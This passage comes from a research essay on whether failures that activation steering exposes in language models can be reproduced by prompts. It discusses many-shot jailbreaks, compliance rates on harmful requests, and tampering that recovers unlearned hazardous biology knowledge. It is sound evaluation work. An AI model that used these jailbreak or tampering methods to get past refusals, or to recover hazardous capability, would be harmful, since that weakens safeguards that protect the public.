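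With natural activations, the correct token's distance was close to zero and SIPIT recovered every prompt. With steered activations, even the nearest token was far away, and the search failed at the first position for every model and prompt. The test is narrow because SIPIT assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original, and a search that stops at the first position has compared only single tokens with no text before them.

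Mishra and colleagues then forced SIPIT to continue with the nearest token at each position. This usually returned the original prompt, even with stronger steering. The model answered the returned prompts without the steered behaviour, so distance alone is a poor guide to which prompts share the failure.

The second experiment placed up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the test request. Such prompts can stop a model from refusing, so the experiment could show whether their activations resemble steered ones. Llama's activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples and moved further away as the number of examples grew, even though Llama increasingly complied at 32 to 64 examples. Distances didn't fall for the other two models either, though they rose less. A version of Llama with its weights rounded to 4 bits gave similar results.

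Some of the extra distance may have nothing to do with refusal, because a long text before the request changes the activations in many ways. Testing equally long harmless examples would show how much. The more important result for a tester is that a prompt caused the failure even though its activations were not close to the steered one. Users may therefore be able to cause a failure with a prompt even when no prompt can produce the steered activation that causes it.

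### Reaching the behaviour instead of the activation

*What's the Magic Word?* (2023) defines an output as reachable if some prompt of at most k tokens causes it. Nobody can try all such prompts, so the outputs that a search produces are only a lower bound on the reachable set.

Mishra and colleagues also measured this kind of reachability by comparing steering against one simple change to the input text on 572 harmful requests. The table shows results for four of the seven models. Every answer without a standard refusal phrase counts as compliance, which can overstate the rates.

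| Model | Unmodified | Changed text | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 48% | 77% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16% | 96% | 98% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4% | 93% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B, trained against activation changes | 0% | 0% | 91% |

In the first three models, text could also produce the same kind of failure as steering. In the last, steering still worked on most requests, but the changed text worked on none. This result is better evidence than the theorems that success with steering doesn't imply success with prompts, although a different text might still make that model fail.

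How well text can reproduce a steering vector's effect seems to depend on the behaviour being steered. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) found text inputs that reproduced almost all of the effect of steering a model into German, but only part of the effect of steering it away from refusal.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, changing one token's activation gives an attention head exactly the output it would have if the prompt had an extra token. This holds for a family of activations at the position that reads the context. Outside this family, the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. However, the proof constructs an edit from a given prompt, and a tester needs to do the reverse. The proof also covers only one layer, with the rest of the context fixed.

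### What each kind of evidence supports

If a model's weights are public, anyone can apply a steering vector that causes the failure, so the failure matters even if no prompt can cause it. The same is true if the developer edits activations in the deployed model, for example to control its tone, and those edits resemble the ones that cause the failure.

Edits can also reveal that a model still has a capability that prompts no longer bring out. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama-3-8B to forget hazardous biology, then tried to recover the knowledge. One training method reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 70% to 26%, about the level of guessing. The best of five prompt-based methods raised it only to 28%. The best of the tampering methods, which included activation changes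 and brief further training, raised it to 66%.

Neither kind of result measures how often prompts cause failures. Random steering made Llama and Qwen comply in about 4% of cases, but users don't choose prompts by drawing random directions in activation space. To estimate the risk from prompts, a tester has to sample or search prompts.

Tampering with a model's internals can still help show which models are more vulnerable to prompts. Across 65 models trained to forget certain knowledge, Che and colleagues found that those more vulnerable to changes in embeddings or activations also tended to be more vulnerable to prompts. Adding tampering results to a statistical model that predicted the worst prompt-based result raised the correlation between predictions and outcomes from 0.77 to 0.83. Attacks that trained the models further usually gave an upper estimate of what prompts could achieve. They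 did at least as well as the best prompt-based method on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as a private method from the UK AI Security Institute on 60.

Nearly all of the 65 models are successive checkpoints from eight training runs on the same original model, so they are less varied than 65 independent models would be. In a separate test of refusal on nine models, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and the success of prompt-based attacks. The conservative estimates also came from changing weights, so they don't show that a search over activations would give equally conservative estimates.

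Evidence of safety in activation space would transfer to prompts more easily than evidence of failure. If a tester could show that no activation in a region causes a failure, and the region contained every activation that a prompt can produce, then no prompt could cause that failure. Showing this is infeasible in thousands of dimensions because it would take too many tests.

### Keeping a search near natural activations

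A search constraint could make activation failures more relevant to prompts, and the simplest is to limit edits to the size of the differences that prompts normally cause. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured these differences for two language tasks, one in Qwen and one in Llama, in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* For each of 64 requests, they compared the activation after correct examples of the task with the activation after shuffled examples. The median difference had length 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, and had almost no effect when shortened to the size of these differences.

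This limit would exclude those vectors, but it could also exclude failures that prompts cause. Shih and colleagues found that copying the activation from the correct prompt into a single layer also had almost no effect, while copying it into that layer and every later one produced the right answer on all 64 requests. A prompt changes many layers and positions at once, so a search that makes one small edit in one layer can miss what a prompt would do. The study covers one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there.

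Other constraints account for the shape of the natural activations as well as the size of the edit. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curved surface to the activations for simple tasks such as counting days of the week. Moving activations along this surface gave more natural outputs than moving them in a straight line. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on activations and uses it to pull edited ones back towards natural ones while preserving their meaning. A tester could use either method to correct the activation after each step of a search. Natural activations often sit in basins where small changes have little effect, so a prompt may reproduce a failure if its activation falls in the same basin as the one the search found, even if the two don't match exactly.

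An easier check is to test whether the edited model can still do ordinary tasks. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that ability falls steadily as an edit moves activations away from natural ones. A loss of ability would then be a sign that prompts may not reach the edited state, but normal performance wouldn't prove that a prompt could.

A tester can check any of these constraints on prompts already known to cause failures. If a constraint excludes the activations these prompts produce, it excludes failures that users can cause. The tester can then collect failures from inside and outside the constraint and search for a prompt that reproduces each one, using the same number of queries per failure. If the search succeeds for 30 of 100 failures inside and 5 of 100 outside, the constraint helps identify failures that prompts can reproduce. Both figures would be lower bounds, since a longer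 search might find more prompts.
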